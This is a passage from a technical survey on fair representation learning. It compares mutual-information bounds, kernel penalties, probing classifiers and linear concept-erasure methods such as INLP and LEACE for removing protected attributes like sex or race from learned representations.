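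The formula requires the true p(a|z), which the developer doesn't have. Cheng and colleagues therefore fit a network q(a|z) by maximum likelihood and use it instead, and the guarantee no longer holds automatically. This network has the same job as an adversary, so one network can supply both CLUB and the adversary's lower bound. For the postcode, the two figures depend on the probability that the network gives to the matching value of A:

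| Probability given to the match | Adversary's lower bound | CLUB with the fitted network | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.15 bits | 0.18 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 80% (correct) | 0.28 bits | 0.60 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 99% | −0.34 bits | 1.99 bits | 0.28 bits |

With an underconfident network, the "lower" and "upper" bounds are both below the true value. An overconfident network gives a CLUB estimate of almost 2 bits for an attribute that contains only 1 bit of information.

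Cheng and colleagues proved that the fitted version remains an upper bound if the joint distribution implied by q is at least as close to the real distribution as to the independent one, measured by KL divergence. The 60% network fails this condition because its divergence is 0.13 bits from the real distribution and 0.03 from the independent one. When the condition fails, the error is still smaller than the divergence between p(a|z) and q(a|z). A well-fitted network therefore gives either a valid bound or a close estimate, but a developer who doesn't know p(a|z) can't verify the fit. A network that has had too few steps to learn the current encoding is likely to be underconfident, which can push the estimate below the true mutual information. The encoder can also swap the codes for the two groups while q is frozen, which takes the correctly fitted figure from 0.60 to −0.60 bits without removing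 any information about the protected attribute.

Felekis and colleagues train the Spotify recommender using a lower bound on mutual information and monitor an upper bound. They penalise information about the user rather than a protected attribute, but the mathematics is the same. The lower bound is InfoNCE, for which a critic learns to pick the true partner from a set of candidates. They applied gradient reversal to it because this was easy to add to the production system. The upper bound is a variant of CLUB that they leave out of the objective. In a production run, both bounds rose while the critic warmed up, then fell once gradient reversal began. They advise penalising the upper bound directly if it does not fall.

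An upper bound is better evidence when it is left out of the training objective, because the encoder isn't trained to exploit its errors. However, the variant of CLUB that Felekis and colleagues use depends on a critic trained with InfoNCE. If that critic misses some of the dependence, both figures can be too low, as in the 60% row of the table.

### Compression

One upper bound holds however badly the networks are trained. Suppose the encoder adds random noise, so that each person's Z comes from a distribution q(z|x,a), usually a Gaussian. Then, as Song and colleagues show,

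I(Z;A) ≤ I(Z;X,A) ≤ E[KL( q(z|x,a) ‖ p(z) )],

where p(z) is any fixed distribution, such as a standard Gaussian. The developer can calculate this divergence from a formula, and no adversary or critic has to be optimal.

However, the bound limits all the information Z carries about a person. A developer who uses it to certify that Z holds at most 0.01 bits about an applicant's sex must also accept at most 0.01 bits about the applicant's suitability. Song and colleagues therefore offer a second constraint based on an adversary's estimate, which is tighter but guaranteed only if the adversary is optimal. They also show that the variational fair autoencoder, which Louizos and colleagues introduced in 2015, gives this compression term a fixed weight of 1 and adds a separate penalty on differences between the groups.

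Compression can target the attribute more selectively if a decoder receives A. When the encoder computes Z from X alone,

I(Z;A) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;X|A).

The developer compresses Z to lower I(Z;X) and trains a decoder to reconstruct X from Z and A together, which keeps I(Z;X|A) high. Because the decoder already has the person's sex, any part of Z that merely repeats it adds to the cost without improving the reconstruction. *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* uses this approach with noisy representations. Gitiaux and Rangwala (2021), in *Fair Representations by Compression*, use it with strings of bits. Their encoder is deterministic, so I(Z;X) is simply the entropy H(Z), and the objective becomes

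minimise E[−log p(x|z,a)] + β · H(Z).

To estimate H(Z), Gitiaux and Rangwala train another network to predict each bit of the code from the bits before it. The network's cross-entropy is an upper bound on H(Z). Both this network and the encoder have lower loss when the code is easier to predict, so they aren't trained against each other. Gitiaux and Rangwala expect this to avoid some of the difficulties of adversarial training.

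In the postcode example, a decoder given an applicant's sex still has 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the postcode. Storing the postcode in Z removes that uncertainty and adds 1 bit to H(Z). This is worthwhile if β is below 0.72, but it leaves all 0.28 bits about sex in the representation. When β is above 0.72, it is better to drop the postcode completely. The encoder can't keep only the part of the postcode that is unrelated to sex, because computing that part would require A as an input.

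Replacing the exact terms with the two networks' losses still gives an upper bound on I(Z;A). The bound contains H(X|A), the uncertainty in the data once A is known. This term is constant, so it doesn't affect training, but nobody knows its value for complex data. The developer can therefore lower the bound but can't use it to tell how many bits of information about A remain in Z.

The identity behind this method fails if the encoder receives A. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues compared their compression method, where only the decoder receives A, with the variational fair autoencoder, where the encoder also receives it. On the Adult dataset, with sex as the attribute, the leakage estimated with MINE was 0.01 to 0.08 for their method and 0.28 to 0.44 for the autoencoder. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues suggest that the extra input explains the difference. Xie and colleagues deliberately gave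 A to their adversarially trained encoder, so a design choice that suits one penalty can undermine another.

### Kernel measures

Kernel penalties measure dependence without training a second network. A kernel k(z,z′) gives the similarity of two representations, for example exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2σ²), where σ sets the distance at which two points count as different. Let W₀ and W₁ be the average similarity of two people within each group, and B the average similarity of two people from different groups. Two common measures are

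MMD² = W₀ + W₁ − 2B (squared maximum mean discrepancy),

D_CS = log W₀ + log W₁ − 2 log B (Cauchy–Schwarz divergence).

With this kernel and exact averages, both are zero only when the groups have the same distribution. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, also handles attributes with many or continuous values. It compares a matrix K of similarities between n people's representations with a matrix L of similarities between their attributes:

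HSIC = tr(KHLH)/(n−1)²,

where H is a matrix that subtracts averages. For a yes-or-no attribute, HSIC is proportional to MMD². Quadratic mutual information replaces the logarithm in I(Z;A) with a squared difference, Σ_a ∫ (p(z,a) − p(z)p(a))² dz, which developers can also estimate with kernels.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, apply D_CS to a model's predictions. They prove that it never exceeds the KL divergence for Gaussian distributions. This is a weakness for removing bias, because D_CS can be small when the KL divergence is large, though they count the tightness as an advantage. Their better argument is that D_CS is less sensitive than MMD to differences in scale between the groups.

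An encoder can also lower a kernel penalty on Z by shrinking its outputs, without removing any information about the protected attribute. Suppose every man has z = 2 and every woman z = −2, with σ = 1. MMD² is then about 2. If the encoder divides all its outputs by 40, MMD² and D_CS both fall to 0.01, but mutual information stays at 1 bit. Z still reveals everyone's sex, and the head can undo the change by multiplying by 40. A developer can reduce this problem by standardising Z or adjusting σ to the spread of Z. Applying the penalty to predicted probabilities, as Liu and colleagues do, also helps, because shrinking the probabilities changes the prediction loss.

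All the penalties so far require labels for A in the training data. *FLAC* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023), which is inspired by quadratic mutual information, does not need them. It trains a separate classifier to recognise A on another dataset, then uses that classifier's features to infer whether two people share the attribute. Its penalty pulls together the representations of people with the same outcome Y but different attributes, and pushes apart those of people with different outcomes but the same attribute. Its success therefore depends on how well the classifier's features capture A in data it was not trained on.

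### Representations that can be counted

If Z can take only a few values, the developer can return to counting. An 8-bit code has 256 values, so two groups give 512 cells, and a large dataset can fill most of them. If the head receives only the code, these counts estimate the actual I(Z;A), and the data processing inequality applies to every decision based on the code. With 64 bits there are again far too many possible codes to count this way, so Gitiaux and Rangwala need a network to estimate the entropy.

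Elhabebe and colleagues count in a different way. Their model detects glaucoma from retinal images, and they want its image representation to be independent of race, gender, ethnicity and language. They learn a dictionary of 64 vectors and compute how close each image's representation is to each of them. These 64 weights sum to 1, so they work like the probabilities of belonging to 64 categories. Averaging them over the whole batch and over each group gives the two entropies in

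I(C;A) = H(C) − H(C|A),

where C is the category. This requires no critic.

But C is only a summary of Z, and the rest of the model still uses the full vector. By the data processing inequality, I(C;A) can't exceed I(Z;A). So, apart from sampling error, the dictionary estimate is also a lower bound on I(Z;A), and it has the same weakness that led Elhabebe and colleagues to reject MINE. If the ratio of men to women is the same in every category, the estimate is zero, even if the vectors for men and women are far apart within each category.

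They compared the dictionary with CLUB by training each version with three random seeds. In a separate test they left out the mutual information penalty altogether and kept the other parts of the method, including the adversaries. The table gives the average fairness gaps over the four attributes and the AUC for glaucoma, all multiplied by 100, with standard deviations:

| Mutual information penalty | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | AUC |
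|---|---|---|---|
| CLUB | 8.2 ± 4.0 | 11.8 ± 6.5 | 73.1 ± 1.2 |
| Dictionary | 5.1 ± 1.2 | 8.7 ± 2.4 | 74.0 ± 3.0 |
| None | 7.0 ± 2.3 | 14.1 ± 2.7 | 75.0 ± 0.8 |

The dictionary has the smallest gaps, but three seeds are very few for differences of this size. CLUB's demographic parity gap is larger than the gap with no penalty. The dictionary's results are also erratic across penalty weights. Its demographic parity gap is 10.7 at half the chosen weight and 6.9 at double. Elhabebe and colleagues conclude that the dictionary is better at minimising leakage, but this comparison measures only decisions and accuracy, not how much information about race or gender remains in the representation.

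Counting is simplest when the penalty applies to the prediction Ŷ. *MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) estimates I(Ŷ;A) in each batch from the model's output probabilities. It uses counting instead of MINE to avoid MINE's instability and tendency to underestimate mutual information. Counting also lets it handle combinations of attributes, such as race, sex and family status. The result does not show whether Z still contains information about A, which is also true of an adversary that receives only Ŷ.

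### What a sample can establish

The best-known limits on estimating mutual information concern large values. McAllester and Stratos, in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018), proved that no method valid for every distribution can certify a lower bound much above log N from N samples. An InfoNCE estimate can be at most log K, where K is the number of candidates, so with 64 candidates it cannot exceed 6 bits. Song and Ermon, in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (2019), showed that the variance of estimators such as MINE can grow exponentially with the true mutual information.

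Neither limit matters much for a yes-or-no attribute, because I(Z;A) is at most 1 bit. In Song and Ermon's analysis, the variance grows at least in proportion to e^I − 1, with I in nats, and this factor is only 1 when I is 1 bit. It is harder to certify that I(Z;A) is small, say below 0.01 bits.

When Z is continuous, a sample can't show that I(Z;A) is small without further assumptions. Suppose every applicant has a different Z and half of them are women. Sex might be unrelated to Z, so that I(Z;A) = 0. Or a fair coin toss might have fixed in advance which sex goes with each possible value of Z, so that I(Z;A) = 1 bit. In both cases the sexes in a sample look like independent coin tosses, so no test can tell the two cases apart. Real encoders don't produce such irregular patterns, but ruling them out requires an assumption about the encoder or about the classifiers that people will use on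 Z.

Even with assumptions, the guarantees require a lot of data. Belghazi and colleagues proved how many samples are sufficient for MINE to come within ε of the best value its critic could reach. This number grows with 1/ε² and slightly faster than the critic's number of parameters. With 10,000 parameters, ε = 0.01 nats and every other constant in the formula set to 1, about 2.8 billion samples are sufficient. This is a worst-case figure, and real estimators may well need far fewer. But it covers only sampling error, not dependence the critic cannot detect.

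Counting has a sampling error in the opposite direction. Even if Z and A are independent, chance differences between the groups make the estimate positive. With K codes, two groups and N people, the excess is about (K−1)/(2N) nats. For 256 codes and 10,000 people, that is 0.018 bits, more than the 0.01 bits the developer hoped to certify. The developer can estimate the excess by shuffling A and recounting, then subtract it.

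The problem is worse during training, when the estimate comes from a single batch. Elhabebe and colleagues use batches of 32 images and a dictionary of 64 categories. If each image were assigned to only one category, most of the occupied categories would contain one image, and the category would seem to reveal the group almost perfectly. They instead use weights that spread each image over many categories, which reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. As a result, the encoder is partly trained to correct differences that exist only in that batch.

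These methods work worst for small groups. If a group makes up 1% of the data, 72% of batches of 32 contain none of its members, and those batches give no information about how Z represents the group. Mutual information also gives such a group little weight. A representation that reveals its members perfectly carries only 0.08 bits about membership, compared with 1 bit for two equal groups. HSIC gives the group even less weight. If similarity is 1 for people in the same group and 0 otherwise, the same MMD² adds about 1/640 as much to HSIC as it would with two equal groups.

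Monnier and colleagues met this problem on the Adult dataset when they penalised differences in true-positive rates, which can be estimated only from the high earners in each batch. High earners make up about a quarter of the dataset, and the penalty worked less well for non-white people, for whom the estimates were least reliable. They recommend batches large enough to include every group. A developer can also average within each group before comparing groups, as Madras and colleagues do in their adversary's score.

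## Can a new classifier still recover the attribute?

After training, a developer can freeze the encoder and train a new classifier, called a probe, to predict the protected attribute A from the representation Z. Any information about A that the probe recovers is leakage. Probes often detect leakage even when the training adversary's accuracy has fallen to chance. If a probe detects none, Z may contain no information about A, or it may contain that information in a form that this kind of classifier can't use.

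### Usable information

An encoder can defeat a logistic regression adversary by splitting the attribute across two bits, as in the earlier example of scrambling. To see why, write the bits as two coordinates of Z, z₁ and z₂. Each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other, and A is the sign of their product. The adversary estimates the probability that A = +1 as

q = 1/(1 + e^−(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + b)).

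Both coordinates average zero in both groups, so the gradient of the adversary's loss is zero at w₁ = w₂ = b = 0. The loss is convex, so no other weights do better. The best logistic adversary therefore assigns everyone a probability of 50%, although Z determines A completely. If the same adversary also receives the product z₁z₂ as an input, its loss can fall almost to zero.

How a developer scores the classifier also matters. A straight line that separates the point (+1,+1) from the other three classifies three of the four combinations correctly, giving 75% accuracy. Logistic regression doesn't find this line because it minimises cross-entropy, not the number of errors.

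Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a family V of allowed classifiers:

H_V(A|Z) = the lowest cross-entropy that any classifier in V achieves when predicting A from Z,

I_V(Z→A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A|Z),

where H_V(A) is the lowest cross-entropy without Z. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. In the example, usable information is zero for logistic regression and 1 bit for a small neural network. An adversary penalises only the information that its own family can use, so a representation may be clean for one family and not for another.

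Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through processing Z, so the data processing inequality doesn't apply. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which is useless to a reader until someone decrypts it. In the two-coordinate example, multiplying the coordinates raises the information usable by logistic regression from zero to 1 bit. The adversary therefore has to be at least as capable as the head.

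Usable information has the advantage that a developer can estimate it from a sample, because choosing the classifier family V supplies an assumption that an estimate of I(Z;A) lacks. Xu and colleagues prove a loose bound on the estimation error. With 10,000 people, 95% confidence and classifiers that never give a probability below 10%, the bound allows an error of 0.18 bits, plus a term that grows with the complexity of V.

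One study also tested representations against adversaries not used in training. It used the Adult dataset with gender as the protected attribute, a German credit dataset with age, and a health dataset with 18 combinations of age and gender. The three families of adversary were a distance-weighted vote of the training examples, a two-layer network and a three-layer network. Each family usually recovered the least from representations trained against it. In one case, the two-layer network predicted the attribute with an AUC of 0.857 from a representation trained against the voting classifier. A weighted vote can approximate almost any pattern given enough data, so the difference probably comes from what each family can learn from a limited sample, not from what it could represent.

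### A probe identical to the adversary

Leakage can remain even when the probe and the adversary have the same design. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained encoders on two sets of tweets to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it had mentioned another user. The first set had race labels that an earlier model had inferred from users' locations and words, so the labels correlated strongly with dialect. The second, PAN16, had gender and age labels for 436 Twitter users. They balanced the data so that neither task correlated with the attribute and guessing gave 50% accuracy.

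They trained the encoders with gradient reversal, froze them, and trained a probe on the same tweets. This table gives the probe's accuracy on a development set:

| Attribute | Task | Without an adversary | With an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Sentiment | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Race | Mentions | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Gender | Mentions | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Age | Mentions | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversaries finished near 50%, and the probes beat them by 5 to 9 points. A likely explanation is that the adversary had to learn from an encoder that kept changing, while the probe could learn from a fixed one. Capacity can't explain the gap, since both networks had one hidden layer of the same size.

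Even these low accuracies allow unequal treatment. An employer who accepted or rejected applicants according to the probe's guesses would accept one group 12 percentage points more often than the other at 56% accuracy, and 26 points more often at 63.1%.

Elazar and Goldberg tested whether the encoder had removed the protected attributes only from the tweets it was trained on. It had failed to remove them even from those tweets, since the probes scored between 58.1% and 64.3% on held-out parts of the training data. On 166,000 new tweets, the race probe for the sentiment task scored 59.7%.

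Strengthening the adversary with hidden layers of up to 8,000 units, values of λ up to 5, or several adversaries at once helped only sometimes. Five adversaries reduced race leakage in the sentiment task from 56.0% to 54.8%, but no configuration worked best in every case or removed the leakage completely. At λ = 5 the sentiment classifier never rose above chance, and with ten adversaries the main task failed to train. When the training data was constructed so that race correlated with sentiment, larger adversaries raised the probe's accuracy from 60.6% to between 63.8% and 69.4%.

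The same pattern appears outside text. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), an adversary's predictions became less accurate during training, but a logistic regression fitted afterwards still recovered considerable information about the attributes.

### Does the leakage carry over to new people?

PAN16 has hundreds of tweets per author, so a random split can put the same person's tweets in both the training and the test data. A probe may then learn habits of those 436 people instead of anything general about gender or age. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, tested this, with Elazar as one of the co-authors. They trained probes on PAN16 and applied them to tweets by other PAN16 authors, to new Twitter samples and to other kinds of text:

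| Test data | Age, no adversary | Age, adversary | Gender, no adversary | Gender, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAN16, other authors | 67.9% | 53.5% | 56.8% | 53.7% |
| New tweets, 100 authors | – | – | 50.9% | 52.6% |
| Another Twitter dataset | – | – | 51.6% | 50.7% |
| Blogs | 50.6% | 55.1% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 49.3% |
| Other social media | 50.3% | 50.2% | 50.3% | 48.3% |

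Barrett and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned correlations specific to one sample, and that these would not bias the model's decisions on new samples. The first claim is well supported, but the second is too strong, because they tested only whether an old probe still worked, not whether a new one would. An employer who has the sex labels and representations of its own applicants can train a new probe on them, and the table doesn't show how well that probe would work.

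The encoders trained without an adversary also failed to transfer, so chance accuracy on hotel reviews is not evidence that adversarial training removed anything. On other PAN16 authors, the probes worked without an adversary and remained significantly better than chance with one. Barrett and colleagues also didn't test race, which had the largest leak. They describe their findings as orthogonal to the claim that adversarial training can fail to remove bias, and I think they are right. An adversary's score during training is still poor evidence of removal, even though a probe's score on one sample is also poor evidence about another population.

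### A larger comparison

The tweet experiments tested only gradient reversal. Cerrato and colleagues compared eight methods on six datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German credit records, bank marketing records, and census income records from Alaska and Hawaii. They fitted models about 225,000 times and automated probes 110,000 times. They chose Alaska and Hawaii because complex classifiers predicted race there much better than linear ones did.

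Their objective was (1−γ) times the prediction loss plus γ times the penalty, so γ = 0.5 corresponds to λ = 1. For each method and dataset, they did the following:

1. They split the data at random into training and test sets, 15 times.
2. For each split, they tried 100 combinations of settings at γ = 0 and kept the one that predicted Y best.
3. They retrained the model with those settings at 11 values of γ from 0 to 1.
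4. They took the second-to-last layer as Z, and software searched over preprocessing steps, types of classifier and settings for the best way to predict A from it.
5. They scored the resulting probe on the test set.

The methods divided according to whether the encoder added noise or rounded its outputs:

| Method | How it limits information about A | Noise or rounding | A recoverable at high γ |
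|---|---|---|---|
| DebiasClassifier | Gradient reversal | Neither | Often |
| Deep Domain Confusion | Penalty on maximum mean discrepancy | Neither | Often |
| LFR | Prototypes, after Zemel and colleagues | Neither | Often |
| NVP | Moves A into one variable, then sets it to zero | Neither | Often |
| VFAE | Variational fair autoencoder | Noise | Near chance |
| ICVAE | Compression, with A given to the decoder | Noise | Near chance |
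| BinaryMI | Random binary units, with mutual information computed directly | Both | Near chance |
| DetBinaryMI | The same with rounding instead of randomness | Rounding | Near chance |

The methods' decisions were about equally fair, and a larger γ generally made them fairer. On COMPAS, gradient reversal gave the best combination of accuracy and fair decisions, but its representations still revealed race. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that weak heads explain this. If A and Y are correlated, a head that predicts Y badly also tends to treat the groups more equally, whatever Z contains. An auditor who checks only the decisions could therefore approve a representation that is unsafe to release.

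The comparison is the broadest discussed here, but it is less favourable to adversarial training than it could be. Tuning accounted for about 216,000 of the 225,000 model fits, all at γ = 0, where the adversary has no effect on the encoder. The search therefore could not identify good adversary settings, although adversarial training is very sensitive to them. The comparison also used a version of LFR from a standard software library that, unlike the original method, gave deterministic, continuous representations.

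The noisy and rounded methods succeeded in hiding the attribute, but the methods without noise were generally more accurate and less variable. Chance-level probe accuracy is only impressive if Z still predicts Y, and at γ = 1 the objective no longer includes the prediction loss.

### Do one-to-one networks keep everything?

Cerrato and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the split. Suppose an encoder is one-to-one, meaning that it never gives two different inputs the same representation. Anyone with Z could then in principle work out X. Computing Z from X can't increase the information about A, and neither can computing X from Z. The two inequalities together give

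I(Z;A) = I(X;A),

and no penalty weight can change this. Cerrato and colleagues argue that a network without noise is always one-to-one if its activation function is, as tanh and the sigmoid are. They say that this holds even when Z has fewer dimensions than X.

That last step isn't true in general, because each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights before applying the activation function, and the multiplication can map different inputs to the same value. In the synthetic example from Zhang and colleagues, the inputs were the protected attribute r and a measurement u that averaged one unit higher when r = 1. The encoder Z = tanh(u − r) has no noise or rounding, and tanh is one-to-one. But u − r has the same distribution in both groups, so I(Z;A) is zero even though the input X contains A (here r). The theorem needs the extra condition that the weights map different inputs to different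 values.

When inputs are discrete, almost all weights leave the attribute recoverable. Suppose u is a test score in whole points, r is 0 for one group and 1 for the other, and training stops at weights that give Z = u − 0.999r. Everyone with r = 0 then gets a whole number, and everyone with r = 1 gets a number ending in .001. The two distributions look almost identical, but a new classifier can read the attribute from the third decimal place, and with equal groups I(Z;A) is a full bit. If u is instead continuous and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same weights leave about 0.0000002 bits.

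*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg et al., 2018) gives the general version. With discrete inputs and a strictly increasing activation function, a network is one-to-one for all but a negligible set of weights, even if later layers have fewer units. With continuous inputs, I(X;Z) is infinite, but this doesn't imply that Z contains information about A. For example, tanh(u − r) carries infinite information about X and none about A.

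For text, which is discrete, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that standard transformer language models almost surely give different prompts different final vectors, and that gradient descent preserves this property. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts with the same vector.

Computers' limited numerical precision also weakens the argument. In 32-bit arithmetic, a sigmoid returns exactly 1 for any input above about 17, so two people with inputs of 20 and 30 become indistinguishable. In the test score example, deliberately rounding to the nearest whole number removes the third decimal place and all information about A with it. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduces that information from one bit to at most 0.00002 bits. This is why the theorem doesn't apply to the four methods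 that performed well.

A developer who measures leakage on rounded vectors must release those vectors, not the originals. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) criticises researchers for the same mistake, because they rounded a network's outputs only to measure information when the network itself did no rounding. Goldfeld and colleagues found that such measurements track how tightly the network clusters its inputs, not how much information it has lost.

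Even where the theorem holds, it only concerns whether information is present, and recovering that information may be very hard. A logistic regression on u − 0.999r would find almost nothing. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models. Only one text fits the hidden states, but finding it efficiently is a separate problem. Nikolaou and colleagues can reconstruct a prompt exactly from the vectors for every position in the text. They leave efficient recovery from the final vector alone to future work, and a developer would normally release only a single vector.

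I don't think the theorem explains much of what Cerrato and colleagues observed, though they say their experiments confirm it. Ordinary classifiers recovered the attribute, so it was not hidden in distant decimal places. The theorem doesn't cover networks with ReLU activations, which turn negative numbers into zero, but a ReLU version of the gradient reversal model also leaked the attribute. NVP leaked it even though it discards a variable. Poorly trained adversaries and penalties that miss some of the dependence would produce the same results. The experiments are better evidence for the practical rule that noise or coarse rounding makes removal easier than for the claim that removal is impossible without them.

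### What a sound leakage test needs

The probe needs test data from people it was not trained on. *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (2026), an audit of models for brain recordings, explains what each way of splitting the data can show. Testing on other moments from the same recordings shows leakage only for people already in the data. Leaving a time gap between training and test data rules out simple copying between neighbouring moments, but only a split by person shows leakage for new people. If the developer intends to use the representation for another population, the test needs labelled data from that population, and both the old probe and a new one trained on that data.

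Testing with one kind of probe isn't enough to show that the attribute is gone. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that at λ = 25 a linear probe predicted the attribute with an AUC of only 0.542, close to guessing. But a linear probe fitted by logistic regression would also score 0.5 in the two-coordinate example, even though Z determines A there. *FairSplit* (2026) shows that this problem occurs in practice. Linear probes recovered the attribute from its "fair" image features with 50–64% balanced accuracy, while a neural network recovered it in every setting.

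Testing a larger probe of the same kind does not replace testing different kinds. In *FairNVT* (2026), increasing an attacking network from 3 to 10 hidden layers raised its accuracy by only about 1%. This suggests that depth was not the limit, but it is little evidence of how well a nearest-neighbour classifier or a set of decision trees would do. A reasonable minimum is to test a linear model, a neural network, a distance-based method and a tree-based method. A proof that covers all classifiers would be better, where one is available.

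The developer should also tune each probe on data separate from the final test set. An automated search like the one Cerrato and colleagues used makes it harder to run the deliberately weak tests that McNamara and colleagues warned about. The developer should then run the same search on a representation trained without the penalty. If the probes fail there too, as they did on hotel reviews, the test can't detect leakage, and chance-level accuracy on the penalised representation is not evidence that the penalty removed the attribute.

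Chance accuracy depends on the group sizes, because a probe can always guess the largest group. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* uses equal numbers from five racial groups, so guessing gives 20%. It uses 20,000 examples for training, 2,500 for choosing settings and another 2,500 for the final score. Shuffling the attribute labels and repeating the procedure gives a further check on the baseline.

The right baseline also depends on which kind of invariance the developer promised. If the protected attribute A and the outcome Y are correlated, a probe can beat chance by predicting Y and guessing A from it. Elazar and Goldberg prevented this by training and testing their probes on data in which both groups had the same mix of outcomes. Balanced data suits a test of class-conditional invariance. For marginal invariance, information about A that comes through Y also counts as leakage, so the test should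 keep each group's real mix of outcomes.

Finally, the test set has to be large enough. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, describe a probe with an AUC of 0.55 on 100 sentences and ask whether the model is unbiased or the test too weak. If Z is unrelated to A, the variance of the AUC on held-out data is

(n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12·n₁·n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. With 50 people in each group, the standard deviation is 0.058, so an AUC of 0.55 is well within chance. With 5,000 in each it is 0.006, and the same AUC is clear evidence of leakage. Hai and Li recommend reporting a null result from too small a sample as "underpowered", not "unbiased". Small groups need particular care. If a group has 100 members in a test set of 10,000, the standard deviation is 0.029, and an AUC of 0.55 is again less than two standard deviations from chance.

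## Can removal be guaranteed?

If a probe fails to recover the protected attribute A from the representation Z, this rules out recovery only by similar classifiers. A guarantee covers a whole class of classifiers, including ones that nobody has trained yet. If that class is limited to linear classifiers, a developer can remove A exactly from a given dataset with a short calculation. Guarantees against all classifiers also exist, but they require either a restricted representation or an assumption that is hard to check.

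Many of these methods perform concept erasure, which edits representations after training so that an attacker can no longer predict A. It doesn't require retraining the encoder, so a developer can also use it on someone else's language model.

### Linear attackers

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP, 2020) removes A one direction at a time. The developer trains a linear classifier to predict A from Z. Its predictions depend only on a person's position along the direction of its weight vector w. The developer subtracts every representation's component along w, which makes that classifier useless, then trains a new linear classifier on what is left. The developer repeats these steps until a new classifier predicts A no better than guessing.

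INLP can remove far more than it needs to. Suppose Z consists of two test scores, z₁ and z₂. Within each sex, both scores have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Men average 1 and women −1 on z₁, and both average 0 on z₂. The best linear classifier uses z₁ − 0.8z₂, because subtracting 0.8z₂ removes variation in z₁ that is unrelated to sex. Removing this direction leaves only the combination 0.8z₁ + z₂, on which men average 0.8 and women −0.8. The next round removes that too, leaving nothing, even though deleting z₁ alone would have been enough.

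Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly what a developer has to remove. They proved that no linear predictor of A can beat a constant guess if, and only if, every group has the same average representation. This holds for every convex loss, meaning one where the loss of an average prediction is never higher than the average loss. Cross-entropy is one example. For a linear predictor with weights w and offset b, equal averages give

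E[loss(b + wᵀZ, A)] ≥ E[loss(b + wᵀE[Z|A], A)] = E[loss(b + wᵀE[Z], A)].

The first step replaces each person's representation with their group's average, which can't raise a convex loss. The second step uses the fact that all groups have the same average. The right-hand side is the loss of a constant guess, so the linear predictor does no better.

Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the linear edit that does so with the smallest mean squared change to Z. For two groups it simplifies to

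r(z) = z − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ],

where δ is the difference between the groups' averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix of Z. Everyone moves along the line that joins the two averages, by an amount that depends on their whole representation. In the example, LEACE replaces z₁ with 0.8z₂, its best linear prediction from the other score. The mean squared change is 1.36, compared with 2 for setting z₁ to zero. A head retrained on the result gains nothing from this, since 0.8z₂ adds nothing to z₂. The benefit is for heads already trained on the original representation.

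Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE and INLP on BERT, a language model whose representations have 768 dimensions. To remove 18 parts of speech, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360, yet a linear classifier could still predict part of speech better than chance. After they removed gender from representations of short online biographies, logistic regression predicted a person's gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting their profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%.

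### What equal averages leave open

In the earlier two-coordinate example, z₁ and z₂ are each +1 or −1, and A is the sign of their product. Both groups average zero on both coordinates, so LEACE changes nothing, although Z determines A completely. Decisions based on a linear score can still be unequal. The score z₁ + z₂ has the same average in both groups, but an employer who accepts people with z₁ + z₂ > 1 accepts half of one group and nobody from the other.

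*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) calls a representation log-linearly guarded if no log-linear model (logistic regression or its multi-class version) can predict A from it better than chance. The paper proves that a later two-class classifier using such a representation can't leak A, but only for a simplified family of models that round every probability to one of two values. This guardedness condition requires more than equal averages, and the two-coordinate example fails it because a threshold classifier can guess A with 75% accuracy.

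With more than two classes, the protection can fail completely. Suppose the head assigns each applicant to one of four departments, one for each combination of signs. A four-class log-linear model can do this with weights proportional to (1,1), (−1,1), (−1,−1) and (1,−1). The assigned department then reveals A with certainty. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that the class scores are linear, but the step that converts them into a predicted class is not. The prediction can therefore reveal what linear erasure removed, although earlier researchers had argued that a linear layer could not recover it.

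The biographies cover 28 professions, so the two-class theorem does not apply to them. With the existing profession classifier, LEACE reduced the typical gap between men's and women's true-positive rates from 0.198 to 0.084. After Belrose and colleagues refitted the classifier to the edited representations, the gap rose to 0.158. Neither theorem limits this gap, which compares men and women in the same profession.

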